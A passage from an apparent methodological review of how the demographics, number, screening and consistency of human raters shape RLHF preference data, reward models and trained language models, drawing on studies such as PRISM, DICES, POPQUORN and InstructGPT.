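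A change of two or three places can mean little in the lower half of the table, where many models had nearly equal scores. Magistral's fall among older people in the UK is harder to dismiss. But HUMAINE has the same weakness as PRISM, because its analysis had no term for topic. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about sport, some of the age difference could come from the questions. The researchers also did not stratify by gender or education, so age came first among only three characteristics.

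How often people chose a tie depended heavily on what they were judging.

| What participants judged | Share of comparisons tied |
|---|---|
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |
| Core task performance and reasoning | 32% at ages 18–34, 39% at 55 and over |
| Communication style | 17–20% across age groups |
| Overall winner | 10% (9.7% at ages 18–34, 12.5% at 55 and over) |

Health, sport, technology and cooking were among the most common subjects, and an ordinary conversation about cooking is unlikely to lead either model to say something unsafe. Petrova and colleagues think the 65% tie rate may have arisen because the conversations didn't bring out the difference between the models, though it could also mean that the models were equally safe. A developer that wants to know whether groups disagree about safety needs provocative conversations like those in DICES.

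Discarding ties can also change a pool's make-up without anyone noticing. If a developer recruited equal numbers of people aged 18–34 and people aged 55 and over, asked which response did the task better, and discarded the ties, the younger group would supply 53% of the remaining comparisons at the tie rates in HUMAINE. The shift is small, but it adds to any imbalance in recruitment.

Other researchers have since reused the data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a version with 174,000 votes on 33 models. HUMAINE and PRISM both compare finished models, so neither can show how much a model would differ if it were trained on the preferences of one age group or region rather than another.

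### Group averages and individual predictions

A difference between groups can be real, and matter for training, even if it barely helps predict any one person's answer. Suppose 70% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 call a reply unsafe. With 1,000 raters in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

In this example, knowing a person's group doesn't help to predict their answer. The best guess is "unsafe" for everyone, whether or not their group is known, and it is right 65% of the time. Group membership also explains only 1.1% of the variance in answers, since each group's rate of "unsafe" answers is 0.05 from the overall rate of 0.65, and 0.05² / (0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 0.011.

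The table repeats the calculation for two other cases. The last column shows the composition bias if 80% of the pool comes from group 1 but the target population is evenly split.

| Share calling the reply unsafe, group 1 / group 2 | Variance explained by group | Correct guesses without knowing the group | Correct guesses knowing the group | Composition bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 60% | 1.1% | 65% | 65% | 3 points |
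| 55% / 45% | 1.0% | 50% | 55% | 3 points |
| 70% / 36% (Black and White raters on the lynching conversation in DICES) | 12% | 53% | 67% | 10 points |

A bias of 3 points is small, but it can change which response scores higher if the target population splits almost evenly. Even with the very large gap in the last row, a third of the guesses are wrong.

Real rating data look more like the first two rows. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets of subjective judgements, including toxicity, politeness and irony. Raters' recorded characteristics, which in some datasets included attitudes as well as demographics, never explained more than 10.6% of the variance in ratings. In POPQUORN, they explained 2.9% for offensiveness and 1.4% for politeness. The text being rated usually explained much more, up to about 70%.

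How much people's characteristics explain also depends on the question. In a US election survey, similar information about people explained 72% of the variance in whom they voted for in 2012. The survey recorded political attitudes as well as demographics, and US voting is highly polarised. People of the same age, race and politics can easily disagree about whether an email is polite. A developer should therefore expect background to matter more for a reply about a presidential candidate than for the tone of a work email, and test each kind of task separately.

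In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to predict the rating that a particular person would give a particular text. They combined five datasets, including POPQUORN and part of DICES, for a total of 147,648 ratings from 2,614 people. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both.

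For raters the model had already seen, demographics slightly improved predictions of how they would judge new texts, and the rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no real difference. For raters the model had never seen, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

The researchers found that the initial gains from demographics came mostly from raters with unique profiles. If only one person in the data is, for example, a Black woman aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. For raters who shared a profile with many others, demographics brought no consistent improvement. The model had learned how certain individuals rate, but very little about how groups rate. Testing on raters the model has already seen can therefore make demographics look useful for predicting new raters'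 judgements when they aren't.

However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than rater IDs did. All the raters in *Beyond Demographics* were from the US, so it can't show how well country predicts ratings. Its main measure was also an F1 score, which would not improve if a model learned that, for example, 70% of one group and 60% of another would choose the same label, because that label is the best guess for both groups.

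The result is a good reason not to estimate an absent rater's ratings from their age and race. A few ratings from that person would be more useful. The make-up of the pool still matters, because composition bias depends on group averages, and a difference too small to predict an individual's ratings can move an average. The strong results for ID numbers also suggest that individuals differ a lot within groups. If so, a pool of ten people with the right demographic mix could be unrepresentative because those ten may be atypical of their groups.

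A developer short of raters from some group might consider having a language model answer as if it belonged to that group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* on three of the same five datasets, covering intimacy, offensiveness and politeness. They compared the distribution of ratings predicted by 23 openly available models with the distribution in each real group, which captures small shifts in probability that an F1 score can miss.

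Without any demographic description, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Describing the rater moved instruction-tuned models' ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most of all on offensiveness. The comparison is rough because each text had only about six ratings, of which one or two might come from a given group, but the pattern held when the researchers adjusted for this. Asking a model to answer as a Black rater could therefore make its labels less like those of real Black raters than giving it no description.

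## Checking whether raters' differences reach the trained model

A difference between two groups' ratings doesn't always change a model trained on them. It can cancel out when a developer turns the ratings into comparisons, or be too small to matter beside what the model learned in pretraining. To find out whether it has changed the model, researchers have to train models on different groups' ratings and compare the results.

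Few researchers have tested whether differences between raters carry through to the trained model. More often, they take finished reward models and check whose opinions the scores match. This requires fewer resources, but it can't establish why a model matches one group better than another.

### Changing only the raters

Suppose a developer wants to know whether having mostly young raters affects the trained model. It could ask 200 younger and 200 older people to judge the same pairs of responses, then train two copies of one base model, one on each group's judgments. If the amount of data and the training settings are the same, the raters are the only systematic difference between the copies. The developer then gives both copies the same new prompts and compares their answers.

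Without these controls, a difference between the models could have other causes. If the groups judged different prompts, one model might have learned mostly from prompts about politics and the other mostly from prompts about cooking. If one group supplied more comparisons, its model would usually move further from its starting point, which could make that group's preferences look stronger than they are.

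The two copies will also differ a little by chance, because another 200 young people would have given slightly different answers. The developer can measure this chance variation by training models on random groups of young people and checking how much the models differ. A 5-point gap between the age groups means little if random groups of the same size typically differ by 4 points, and much more if they typically differ by 1.

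### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came close to this design. They recruited participants in the US and Germany through Prolific and removed about a quarter of them for failing attention checks, rushing or giving suspiciously uniform ratings. That left 1,095 people, split almost evenly between the two countries.

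The prompts all concerned gender, and many were hostile. One asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A small model with no safety filtering wrote the responses, sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five responses on a 5-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. This gave 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. About three participants rated each of the 1,761 responses, and in 85% of cases they did not all give the same rating.

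The table lists the statistically significant differences between groups. An odds ratio above 1 means the first group tended to give higher ratings. The last column converts the odds ratio into the share of the first group that would agree a response has the quality if 40% of the comparison group agreed.

| Groups compared | Quality | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 40% of the comparison group did |
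|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 46% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 49% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 51% |
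| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 28% |

Ali and colleagues describe the first row as men rating responses "18% less toxic". The 18% is a change in the odds, so the difference in how many people agree is smaller than it sounds. Their analysis included rater effects, which makes these results more trustworthy than the original POPQUORN ones. But they estimated 70 group differences, and three or four would reach the 5% level by chance.

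They then used DPO to train seven openly available models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. They used the toxicity ratings to compare genders, and the emotional awareness ratings to compare political and ethnic groups. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' responses from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. The table shows the average differences across the seven models.

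| Training data compared | Quality scored | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

The political gap of 0.049 means that the judge counted about five more responses in every 100 as emotionally aware. That is more than half the effect of training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings, which raised the score by 0.083 over the untrained model. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and the gender gap is a smaller share of that effect.

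The group differences did not carry over to the quality a model wasn't trained on. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings had similar emotional awareness (p = 0.86), and which political or ethnic group supplied the emotional awareness data made no significant difference to toxicity (p = 0.50 and 0.88, respectively). However, training on everyone's toxicity ratings did raise emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on emotional awareness itself.

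Ali and colleagues gave each model in a comparison the same number of ratings and the same starting point, but they did not hold the rated responses fixed. According to the supplement to *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, each participant rated five responses drawn at random from a shared pool. The 138 Black participants therefore supplied at most 690 ratings per quality and covered no more than 39% of the responses. An equally large sample of White participants' ratings would mostly concern other responses. Random drawing prevents a systematic mismatch between the responses each group rated, but it adds noise to the comparison.

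The p-values also leave out an important source of chance, which is who happened to take part. All seven models learned from the same people's ratings, so their agreement is evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one architecture, but not that another 138 Black participants would have produced the same result. None of the experimental conditions compared two random groups of similar people, which would have shown how large a gap to expect from chance alone.

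The models were also weak. Two of the seven scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, the score expected from guessing. The experiment is still some of the most direct evidence that changing the raters can change a trained model, but a developer shouldn't expect the same 5-point gap in a current assistant.

### Why generous raters did not produce higher scores

Conservative and Black participants rated responses higher for emotional awareness than liberal and White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness.

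Generosity alone can't explain this. Scoring every response more generously or more strictly doesn't change which one a rater scores higher, and DPO uses only that preference. A group's average rating therefore can't predict how a model trained on its comparisons will behave. This also applies to gender and toxicity, even though those results happen to run in the direction most people would expect.

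Something else must have caused the gap, but the experiment doesn't identify it. The groups may have ranked the responses differently. For example, perhaps one group thought practical advice showed more emotional awareness, while the other wanted the response to name the person's feelings.

Generous raters may also have supplied less useful comparisons. If liberals give two responses 5 and 4 but conservatives give both 5, only the liberals' ratings show a preference. Each participant saw five of 1,761 responses and would rarely have rated two answers to the same prompt, so most comparisons probably combined scores from different people. A mediocre response could then be preferred to a good one because its rater was more lenient. Groups whose members varied more in strictness would produce noisier data.

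However, differences in noise don't obviously explain the ethnic gap. Black participants agreed with each other about toxicity more than White participants did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 compared with 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Liberals agreed slightly more than conservatives, at 0.39 and 0.33. Agreement about emotional awareness could have been different.

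A third possibility is that GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness was closer to that of liberal and White participants. An automatic judge costs little and applies the same prompt to every model, but its scores also reflect preferences from its own training. The language models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested gave judgements closer to those of White and college-educated raters. If GPT-4o-mini does too, it would favour a model trained on White participants' preferences even if Black participants preferred the other model.

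Two experts checked the judge on 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time. With so few responses, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Random mistakes by the judge would affect every model alike and mostly cancel out when the models are compared, but a preference for one group's style would not cancel out, and it can't be detected from an overall agreement rate.

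A better test would have new Black and White raters judge both models' responses without knowing which model wrote each one. If each group preferred the model trained on its own group's ratings, that would be good evidence that the models had learned the groups' different preferences. If both groups preferred the same model, a difference in data quality would be a more likely explanation for the difference between the models.

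### Disagreement or data volume?

Ali and colleagues also tested the effect of combining several people's toxicity ratings before training. The reductions in toxicity below come from their experiment, and the numbers of labels follow from its design.

| What happened to the ratings of each response | Labels left for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all of them | 5,475 | −0.242 |
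| Took the average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Picked one at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Kept the response only if everyone agreed | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses it. But the datasets differed in size. Requiring full consensus left about a twentieth as many labels as keeping all the ratings, so its poor result could come almost entirely from a lack of data.

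The random-pick condition helps to separate these explanations because it doesn't favour the majority, so minority opinions stay in the data in roughly their original proportion. The condition still lost 40% of the reduction in toxicity, so having fewer ratings could account for the whole gap between keeping all ratings and majority voting.

Averaging makes it even harder to credit disagreement. It replaces three people's ratings with one number, which hides whether they disagreed, and it did almost as well as keeping everything. It also clearly did better than majority voting with the same number of labels. This may be because a vote among three people on a 5-point scale often has no winner. If they choose 2, 3 and 5, the tie-break picks one of those ratings at random, while the average is a sensible 3. Majority voting would probably lose less information with 20 raters per response, or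 with a yes-or-no question. (The choice of rule also involves questions of fairness, which a toxicity score can't settle.)

Toxicity also fell more when the ratings had more categories, by 0.242 with the original 5-point scale, 0.225 with three categories and 0.198 with two. The two-category version left out neutral ratings, so the weakest result again came from the smallest dataset. Participants had given all their ratings on the 5-point scale, and might have answered differently if asked a yes-or-no question.

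In the last experiment, Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together and compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt against each other. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. GRPO trains on responses that the model writes during training, which no participant had rated, so its weak result may reflect the difficulty of turning a fixed set of ratings into rewards for new responses. Even so, the choice of training method affected toxicity four times as much as the difference between men's and women's ratings did, so a developer comparing rater groups has to keep the method constant.

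### Audits of finished reward models

An audit tests a model that someone else has trained. The auditor gives the model questions, compares its scores with people's answers and checks which groups' answers it matches best.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, audited seven openly available reward models. For each question from a US opinion survey, the reward model scored every possible answer. Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 1:

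share of answer c = e^(r(c)) / (sum of e^r over all the answers)

These shares were then compared with the answers of 60 demographic groups:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance between the two sets of shares / largest possible distance)

An alignment of 1 is a perfect match. Elle also measured alignment with PRISM participants, which depended mainly on the reward model. The best reward model had an alignment of 0.930 with participants as a whole, and the worst had 0.732.

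Some of that gap may come from how widely the scores are spread. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no". A reward model that scores "yes" 1 and "no" 0 gives them shares of 73% and 27%, for an alignment of 0.87. If it scored them 4 and 0, the shares would be 98% and 2%, and the alignment only 0.62. Both versions score "yes" higher, so using either one to pick the better answer would give the same result.

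The order of the groups was more consistent across reward models. On the US survey, the average correlation between two reward models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. It reached 0.91 for income groups but was only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

It is unlikely that the makers of all these reward models mainly hired raters from the American South. A group may instead rank well because its members disagree with one another, even if the reward model has learned nothing about their views. Scores that are close together produce nearly even shares, which are most similar to the answers of any group whose members are split.

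Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a more direct measure in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. They took pairs of responses that PRISM participants had scored and counted how often each of nine reward models preferred the same response as the participant. The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

| Participants grouped by | Gap in agreement across the nine reward models |
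|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 |

Li and colleagues suggest that location and religion matter because companies hire raters in a few countries where people speak good English and wages are low. They also suggest that gender matters less because raters are more evenly divided between men and women. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers had no records of who rated the reward models' training data.

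The figures for religion are also inflated, because comparing the highest and lowest of many groups produces a bigger gap than comparing two or three, especially when some groups are small. Li and colleagues' significance tests have the same problem as the original POPQUORN analysis. They work on comparisons rather than people, and a PRISM participant who scored four responses in each of six conversations supplies 36 comparisons.

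A reward model can also agree with one group of raters more than another when both groups have the same preferences. Suppose one group rates more carefully and chooses the response it really prefers 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the other. A reward model that had learned their shared preferences perfectly would agree with the first group's choices 80% of the time and the second group's 70% of the time.

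In another test, Li and colleagues asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then had reward models score the answers. Answers written as a non-binary person scored −6.02 on average, compared with −5.57 for a man and −5.47 for a woman. Non-religious answers scored higher than those for any religion. These differences could matter a lot to users who want answers from a lower-scoring group's perspective, but they depend on how well GPT-4o imitates people. A low score may reflect a poor imitation rather than a penalty for the views that real members of the group hold.

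Li and colleagues then trained two reward models to give the different groups' answers more similar scores. The average gap in agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. Both models got worse at picking good responses, and one model's score on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 84.9 to 73.9. A smaller gap is only an improvement if the scores still track what people want, because a reward model that gave every response the same score would treat all groups equally but be useless.

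Other audits have looked at dialect and country. Mire and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, using synthetic text, and Elle cites their work as evidence of dialect bias. Ryan and colleagues (2024) compared language models before and after preference training. According to Li and colleagues, the training improved performance more for people in some places than in others. Comparing the same model before and after training removes some of the influence of pretraining, but the prompts, responses or written instructions could still have caused the difference between places.

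### Pretraining and the choice of responses

An audit might find that a reward model gives lower scores to answers in African American English. The raters may have preferred standard English. The base model may have seen too little of the dialect in pretraining to handle it well. Or the raters may never have seen a good answer in the dialect, so the reward model has to extrapolate. All three would look the same in the audit, but recruiting different raters would directly address only the first.

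Pretraining can have a lasting effect on a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) reversed the experiment described at the start of this section by keeping the preference data and training settings the same and changing the base model, using either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They then gave each reward model a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and recorded how it scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

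Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. In one earlier pair of reward models, which the same developer trained on the same preferences, the highest-scoring answers were versions of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. The base models showed the same contrast before any reward training. An auditor who saw only one of the two reward models might therefore conclude that the raters were individualists, or the opposite, depending on the base model.

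More preference data reduced the gap but didn't reliably remove it. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma, and even that was not enough for the difference between either model and Alibaba's Qwen. These tests mostly used one-word answers and reward models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, so the effect on full responses from larger models may differ.

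Audits that compare reward models from different developers can't easily separate the raters' effects from the base model's, because the raters and the base model usually change together. This is less of a problem for Ali and colleagues, who compared rater groups within each base model. Existing preferences can't create a gap between two copies of the same base model, although they may affect how easily new ratings change it.

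The responses shown to raters also limit what a model can learn about their preferences. If a user asks how to cope with a death and both candidate responses are secular, religious raters cannot show that they would have preferred a mention of prayer. Religious and secular raters could then produce the same comparisons, and the reward model would have to rely on what it learned in pretraining to score responses that mention prayer. A model may therefore ignore religion even if many of its raters were religious.

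The source of the responses can distort the audit. *RewardBench 2* (2025), an updated version of the test described earlier, reports that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by their own base model. The effect remained after separating reward models by their training data. If one group of participants liked Llama's answers, a Llama-based reward model's scores would appear to match that group's preferences even if none of its raters came from the group.

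An auditor can narrow down the cause by comparing reward models that share preference data but not a base model, or a base model but not preference data. Two of Li and colleagues' nine reward models were built on the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the largest gap between religious groups was 14.9 percentage points in one and 9.9 in the other. The difference probably comes from how the two were trained, but their training datasets could have had different prompts and responses as well as different raters. To isolate the raters' effect, someone with access to the original data would have to collect new ratings of the same responses and retrain.

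### Traits passed on through neutral conversations

Raters might also influence a model on subjects they never judged. If Chilean raters prefer a certain kind of answer about cooking, for example, a model trained on those preferences might move towards Chilean opinions about immigration. This would make it much harder for a developer to control raters' influence by choosing which topics they judge.

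An exploratory test checked whether raters' differences reach the trained model, using only the PRISM conversations with no set theme. The researchers trained four copies of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, one for each of the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico, on about 600 comparisons from people in that country. They then asked the models questions from international opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of each country's public.

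The models did not reliably match the opinions of the country whose raters they learned from. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the US and UK models matched their own country about 0.02 better than they matched the other three on average, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs 0.03 and 0.02 worse. All four uncertainty intervals included zero. This small pattern probably has nothing to do with the raters, because all four models matched US and UK opinion best, and four identical models with that tendency would have produced the same pattern.

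The two models differed slightly in style. The US model used more colons and the UK model more question marks, but only three of 22 features differed reliably, and about one would be expected to by chance. A classifier told the two models' writing apart 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Participants had chosen their own subjects and rated different responses, so the differences in punctuation could come from the conversations rather than from national taste.

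With such a small model and so few comparisons, the test could easily have missed a real effect. A stronger test would have people in each country rate the same neutral responses and train several models per country to measure chance variation.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that an AI judge's preference for a particular animal could pass to a small model through the judge's scores on meaningless text. They did not detect this when the judge and the model came from different families, and they did not test human raters.

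## Recruiting and screening raters

A developer builds a rater pool in stages. It chooses a source of raters, sets any quotas, decides how many people to hire and how much each will label, screens applicants, and later removes some of the people it hired. Each stage can change whose preferences reach the model, and a later stage can undo an earlier one, as when a screening test cancels out a quota.

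### Sources and quotas

Lambert estimates that a small preference-data contract with a vendor costs about $500,000, and expects buyers to discard a larger share of early batches than of later ones because of quality problems. Citing public reporting, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that vendors' workers can be concentrated in a few regions and share the same tools, policies and schedules.

The source a project recruits from limits which raters it can hire. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues ran separate studies on Prolific in 33 countries, with quotas meant to recruit similar numbers from each world region. But outside the UK and the US, most of Prolific's workers were in Europe and North America. The final dataset has 129 people from Australia and New Zealand but only 60 from Asia (excluding the Middle East), and 42% of all participants came from the US and the UK.

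For those two countries, Prolific offered samples of at least 300 people matched to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. People in these samples can still be unusual in other ways. All of PRISM's participants had signed up to do paid tasks online, and only 10% said in late 2023 that they were not at all familiar with language models.

Developers that hire contractors may not be able to use demographic quotas. OpenAI's InstructGPT team (Ouyang et al.) wrote that it could not select contractors by demographic criteria for legal reasons. Instead, it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, and tried to hire people who together covered a broad range. This measures applicants' confidence, which is a weak substitute for knowing which groups they belong to.

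### How many raters?

Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to simulate what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew participants at random, let each group pick the model its members rated highest on average, and measured how much other people liked that model. They compared seven sampling schemes:

| People who choose the model | Size of the group |
|---|---|
| Representative sample | 10, 20, 50 or 100 |
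| Men only | 100 |
| White people only | 100 |
| People aged 45 and over only | 100 |

Small groups chose worse models more often. Groups of 100 appeared at least as likely as smaller groups to reach any given level of satisfaction. This is partly because small groups supply little data. Ten PRISM participants provide about 280 comparisons on average, spread over 210 possible pairs of models, while 100 provide about 2,800. The simulation can't separate the benefit of more people from the benefit of more ratings.

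Groups drawn from a single part of the population tended to choose models that suited people outside it less well. In the US, a group of 100 men made worse choices for the public than a representative group of 100 people.

The all-White groups appeared to choose better models for the US public, on average, than representative groups of 100 did, but non-White people were worse off. An average can rise even when many people lose. For example, if a choice raises satisfaction by 2 points for 70% of people and lowers it by 3 points for the other 30%, the average still rises by half a point (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5).

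A large enough representative sample would always find the model with the highest average rating, but a sample of only 100 people often picks a different one by chance. White participants may have missed the top model less often because they agreed more clearly on it, but Kirk and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Researchers could not have found a model that most people preferred by sampling participants differently. The most popular model in the US was participants' first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it. They saw at most four models at once, so picking at random from four would have given 25%. Its share could only have been lower if they had compared it with all 20 other models.

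The results were similar in the UK and when the researchers filled in ratings for models a participant hadn't seen. But the researchers didn't train any models, and they say the ideal experiment would train a separate one on each group's feedback. The groups also talked about different topics, so a group may have chosen a model that was good at its own topics. The simulation is decent evidence against letting ten people choose between finished models, but it doesn't show how many raters a reward model needs.

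### Many labels from few people

Hiring 100 people to give 50 labels each is usually easier than hiring 5,000 people to give one each. But several labels from one person partly reflect that person's habits, so they carry less information than the same number of labels from different people, as the POPQUORN ratings showed.

The design effect measures how much precision this costs. Let m be the number of labels per rater, and ρ the correlation between two labels from the same rater (the intraclass correlation). If a single label has variance σ², the average of one rater's m labels has variance

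(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent labels would give σ²/m, so the variance is larger by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally precise. With 100 raters, 50 labels each and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 5,000 labels are as precise as about 1,450 independent ones. The table compares different numbers of raters for the same total of 5,000 labels and ρ = 0.05.

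| Raters | Labels each | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 25.95 | 193 |
| 40 | 125 | 7.20 | 694 |
| 100 | 50 | 3.45 | 1,449 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.20 | 4,167 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 5,000 |

If the 100 raters gave 100 labels each instead of 50, the total would double but the equivalent number would rise only to 1,681. With 200 raters giving 50 labels each, it would rise to 2,899. The original 100 raters could not raise it above 100/0.05 = 2,000, however many labels they gave.

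The value of 0.05 is an illustration. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters. POPQUORN suggests it can be much higher. The 3.6-fold rise in its standard errors, with about 50 ratings per person, implies a design effect of about 13 and a ρ of about 0.24. At that value, the 5,000 labels would be worth fewer than 400 independent labels. Preference comparisons probably have a lower ρ, because a rater's general strictness cancels out.

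Raters can also resemble one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to raters who share a vendor, and so might share training and working conditions. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200, one label each and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 labels are worth about 48 independent ones. These values are also illustrative, but they are a good reason to use several vendors.

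InstructGPT's reward model was trained on about 33,000 rankings by roughly 40 people. If each person did an equal share and ρ was 0.05, those rankings carried about as much information as 780 independent ones. Splitting each ranking into comparisons adds more repetition. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from a ranking together.

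The design effect applies to averages, such as how often people prefer the longer answer. A reward model also has to learn about thousands of different prompts, and one person's labels on 50 prompts can teach it more about those prompts than 15 labels from 15 people. Extra labels from the same raters therefore still help the model learn the range of tasks, but they provide much less information about what people outside the pool would prefer. A low design effect also does not remove composition bias.

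### InstructGPT's screening test

OpenAI wanted raters who could recognise harmful content and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Ouyang and colleagues therefore gave applicants four tasks in or before 2022.

| Task | What the researchers looked for | Approximate cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flag sensitive prompts and responses | Agreement with the researchers' own labels | 75% |
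| Rank several responses by quality | Agreement with the researchers' own rankings | 75% |
| Write replies to sensitive prompts | The researchers' marks, from 1 to 7 | Average of 6 |
| Name the topics or groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | A broad range across the team | None |

The cutoffs were flexible, and the team used its judgement to make the final choice from anonymised results. "Sensitive" covered anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political and judgemental content. Whether a political remark is sensitive depends partly on the reader's politics, so an applicant could lose marks for disagreeing with OpenAI's staff as well as for carelessness.

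A small difference in views can have a large effect on who passes screening. Suppose applicants come equally from two groups and must agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 50 comparisons. If members of group 1 agree with them 80% of the time on average, and members of group 2 agree 70% of the time, about 81% of group 1 would pass but only 22% of group 2. Group 1 would then make up 79% of the rater pool.

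A quota would restore group 2's share of the pool, but the pool might still under-represent what most of the group thinks. If the developer kept testing members of group 2 until they made up half the pool, it would tend to hire those whose opinions were closest to its own staff's.

The 75% cutoff was also demanding. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The tasks were different, but an applicant who agreed with the researchers as often as they agreed with one another could plausibly have missed the cutoff. The screened raters were also less consistent than unscreened contractors from the same vendors, agreeing with one another 72.6% of the time compared with 77.3%.

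If raters are meant to represent the public, it would be better to screen them on things that don't depend on their opinions, such as whether they read the responses and understood the question.

Only 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. Three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and men and women were almost evenly represented. About 53% identified as Southeast Asian, 32% as White and 11% as Black. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or three or four people each. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish figures for the applicants they rejected, so nobody can tell from the survey whether the vendors or the screening test shaped this mix.

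### What developers disclose

Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no open model comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preferences. For the latest models, outsiders don't know how much of the preference data came from people and how much from AI.

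To check for the problems described here, outsiders would need to know the raters' nationalities, but also how many labels each rater gave, what the screening test rewarded, and how many people from each group failed the test or were later removed.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Once labels start to arrive, a developer can look for raters who contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether a response reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on subjects they had no opinion about, and often answered differently when asked again.

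They divide responses into four types. To illustrate these types, they found 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated the same model's identical reply to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale.

| Type of response | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Remove it or give it less weight |
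| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask the question better and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact: the task went wrong | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

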